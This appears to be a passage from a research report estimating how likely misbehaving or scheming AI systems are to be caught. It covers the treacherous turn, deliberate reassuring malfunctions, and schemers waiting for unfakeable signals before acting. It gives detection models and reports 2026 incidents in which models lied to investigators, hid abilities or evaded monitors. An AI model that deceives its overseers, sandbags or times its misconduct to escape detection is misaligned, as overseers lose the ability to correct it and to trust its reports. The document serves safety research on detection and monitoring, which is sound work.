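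An AI can make a treacherous turn without having pretended beforehand. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It does this through good work until it is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Before that, it has nothing to hide, so nobody could catch it in a lie. *Treacherous Turn* similarly points out that a weak agent may cooperate because it gains more from trade than from force.

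Bostrom also suggests that an AI might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way. The engineers who investigated would think they had learned something important and would trust the next system more, even though it might have similar goals. This is speculative, and it works only if the AI doesn't mind being shut down, but if it happened, a visible error would make overseers less careful.

Goertzel holds the opposing view. In his essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he writes that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) calls his view the "sordid stumble" and defines it as the claim that an AI with bad values will show them through its conduct before it has learned to deceive people.

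Baum and colleagues divide the treacherous turn into three stages. While the AI is simple, its values make no practical difference. At an intermediate level, it realises that people would correct it if they knew its values, and learns to pretend. Finally, it becomes powerful enough to stop pretending. Goertzel doubts the intermediate stage, because he expects the AI to do something objectionable before it has learned both that people object and how to fake good behaviour.

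Goertzel's essay also discusses an argument by Richard Loosemore about misunderstood instructions. If an AI put everyone on a dopamine drip when asked to maximise human happiness, it would be ignoring most of what it knew about the request. Such an AI should have failed much simpler requests long before, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks.

This is a good reason to expect early signs of misunderstanding. Anthropic reported one such sign in Mythos 5, which took the 2026 date on its systems as proof that its surroundings were staged. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that understands its instructions but has a different aim, because it can keep stacking blocks correctly for as long as that is useful.

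Goertzel also thought that systems based purely on reinforcement learning would be too inefficient to learn complex human values, so their faults might not matter. Current models learn first from human writing and then from reinforcement, so it is unclear how well his argument applies to them.

#### How much the disagreement matters

Baum and colleagues gave Goertzel's view a weight of 0.9 and Bostrom's 0.1. They reasoned that the AIs of 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. They had little confidence in these numbers and offered them mainly as an illustration.

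In their model, the choice between the two views makes little difference. They put the chance that people fail to contain a dangerous AI at 60% if Bostrom is right and 50% if Goertzel is. Reversing the weights on the two views would raise their estimated probability of catastrophe only from about 25% to 29%. The change is small almost entirely because they set the two chances only ten points apart, and they had little evidence for that gap.

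Their reason for favouring Goertzel is out of date. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 kept up a false story across two accounts and made Demir doubt a correct conclusion. AISI researchers also failed to identify models that had learned to hide their abilities.

Goertzel's order of events seems more accurate so far, since models have misbehaved openly and nobody has yet found one that deceived its overseers for a long time. But we would see this order under either theory, because a model that was still deceiving its overseers would not be in the record.

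Baum and colleagues also point out that whether people see through an AI depends on their effort as well as its skill, so a poor deceiver can succeed if nobody is trying hard to catch it. The 2026 incidents strongly support this. Anthropic's models didn't try to conceal their break-ins from the company, yet one break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

### What scheming would cost an AI

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. His gut estimate was a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than a person would scheme if trained by the standard methods of 2023 on varied long tasks. The estimate does not cover whether anyone would notice.

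Several of Carlsmith's considerations make discovery more likely. A schemer has to keep checking whether an opportunity to act is real or a trap. He compares the schemer to someone planning a theft in a state where the police watch everyone, set traps and control much of what people know. If the schemer waits too long, people have time to improve their defences, perhaps with its help. If it spends too much effort on checking, its work suffers. Lies also take effort to keep consistent. For example, a murderer has to invent an account of the evening, while an innocent person can remember it.

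Sabotage is riskier than waiting. A spy on the Manhattan Project could appear loyal just by doing his job, but to sabotage the project he would have had to do something a loyal colleague would not.

The same risks give a schemer a reason to do nothing for a long time. If people caught one, they could use it as a warning to others and study how it came about, so Carlsmith expects that schemers might avoid any misconduct until they were extremely confident of getting away with it. An AI that hasn't yet misbehaved gives overseers no errors to find. It might even wait for a signal that people can't fake, such as the factors of a number so large that nobody is close to factoring it, an example Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

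Scheming may take very little extra reasoning. Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence for each input. If deciding to scheme takes ten of them, that is 0.1% of the total. He thinks a difference of this size could make training favour honest models, though other influences might easily outweigh it. An overseer would be very unlikely to notice it, whereas the logins Freund noticed were taking more than twice as long as before.

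Deception also becomes easier as the deceiver's advantage in ability grows. An adult playing a bluffing game with children can win with little effort, and a model far more capable than its monitors might deceive them just as easily. This makes the early-warning view more plausible for today's models than for much more capable ones, unless monitoring improves as quickly as the models do.

A misaligned AI that wants only a high score on its current task is much easier to expose than a schemer, because researchers can offer it a high score for misbehaving and see what it does. Carlsmith calls this an honest test because it doesn't depend on fooling the AI. A schemer might turn the offer down because it expects to gain more by waiting. Turning it down is therefore good evidence that an AI isn't a simple score-seeker, but weak evidence that it isn't a schemer.

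### A simple model of exposure

The formula for repeated acts needs two changes to cover many copies of an AI. Let s be the chance that an act includes a visible slip, v the chance that someone notices a slip and understands it, and n the number of acts. Let c be the chance that all the copies share a strategy that never slips. The chance of exposure is then

(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − s × v)ⁿ]

If 1% of acts include a slip and people notice half of the slips, each act carries a 0.5% risk of being caught. Both inputs are illustrative, as is the 30% chance of a shared strategy in the right-hand column.

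| Number of acts | Chance of exposure if all acts are independent | With a 30% chance of a shared strategy that never slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| 100 | 39% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 70% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 70% |

If the acts are independent, the chance of exposure passes 50% after 139 acts and is close to 100% after a thousand. Allowing for a possible shared strategy keeps that chance from rising above 70%, however often the AI acts.

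The chances of noticing different slips may not be independent either. "Half of all slips" could mean that each slip has an even chance of being noticed, or that there is an even chance somebody is watching the right place and otherwise nobody sees anything. In the second case, a thousand acts give only a 50% chance of exposure, or 35% allowing for the possible shared strategy. OpenAI's message board was closer to the second case.

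The model also shows that a long clean record almost rules out a careless AI but is much weaker evidence against a careful one. Suppose overseers initially see a 10% chance that an AI is misbehaving and will do so a thousand times. If they notice nothing and all the acts are independent, they should lower that chance to about 0.07%. If the acts might share a strategy, they should lower it only to about 3.3%, and nearly all of that is the chance that the AI is misbehaving without making mistakes.

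### Estimates for three kinds of AI

The ranges below are judgements based on the human and AI cases, and do not follow from the model alone. They give the chance that an AI that misbehaves often is found out by its overseers within a year of its first offence, or that someone finds out about an AI planning one serious act before it succeeds.

| Kind of AI | With nobody looking | With live monitoring and searches of stored records |
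|---|---|---|
| Frequent and careless | 20–50% | 80–95% |
| Frequent and careful | 1–10% | 30–70% |
| Rare and deliberate | Under 1% | 5–25% |

The figures for monitoring and searches include discoveries that didn't depend on an error by the AI, so they are upper limits for the broad count of self-exposure.

#### Frequent and careless

The agents in the 2026 incidents are the best examples of an AI that misbehaves often and carelessly, since they made little effort to hide from the people who ran them. At one of the three organisations, OpenAI, a side effect alone led staff to some of the misconduct, although they misunderstood what they found. Three organisations are a very small sample, so the estimated range for discovery when nobody is looking is wide.

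All three organisations found the misconduct once they had good alerts or searched their records. OpenAI's experimental monitor caught 95% of cheating on coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning. The range goes no higher than 95% because Anthropic's first search missed one of four incidents, and one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5. The range could still be too high, because organisations that failed to find their own incidents are missing from the evidence.

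Searches by other developers would help to settle this. The estimate of how often incidents are discovered when nobody is looking for them should fall if the searches find many old incidents that nobody noticed at the time, and rise if the developers' staff had already come across most of them during ordinary work.

#### Frequent and careful

An AI that misbehaves often and tries to leave no trace might put small faults in code or take computing time for its own use. Workplace fraud is the closest human comparison. Accidents and confessions exposed 5% of the discovered cases, and presumably a smaller share of all frauds. The upper end of the estimate, 10%, allows for slips like the one that exposed the XZ backdoor.

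The estimate of 30% to 70% with monitoring is based partly on the one-third of company frauds that ordinary scrutiny detects and the half of the Venona codenames that investigators identified. The upper end is close to the 72% of Pittsburgh's most frequent young offenders who had a conviction. Many of those boys were presumably not very careful, so a careful AI should avoid discovery at least as often as they did if the monitoring is no better than ordinary policing.

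A large number of acts makes misconduct easier to detect only if the monitor flags misconduct more often than innocent work. The monitor did not do so for the model trained to evade it.

Developers could narrow this range by telling some agents to misbehave secretly thousands of times and recording which acts their monitors missed. If the misses were scattered at random, the estimate should move towards 70% or beyond. If the monitors caught some methods every time and others never, it should move towards 30%.

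#### Rare and deliberate

For an AI that needs only one act, the model gives at most a 0.5% chance of exposure. But few serious harms take only one act. The XZ attacker prepared for more than two years, and Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions to publish its malicious package. If the preparation is visible and each step could go wrong, the estimates for an AI that acts often and carefully are a better guide.

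Monitoring should help, but the evidence is thin. About 26% of known American spies were intercepted before they passed any information. If as many spies escaped as were caught, the true share would be about 13%. In Anthropic's experiment, a single AI investigation found a planted objective 13% of the time, and pooling many investigations raised this to 42%. The investigators knew there might be something to find, so the range estimated here stops well below 42%. The high clearance rate for murder is not a useful comparison, because it counts cases solved after the harm was done.

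Better methods for examining a model's internals could raise this estimate considerably. In an earlier version of the experiment, only the human teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the planted objective. The estimate should rise if such teams kept succeeding without being told whether there was anything to find. It should fall if researchers found models that behaved badly except when they recognised a test.
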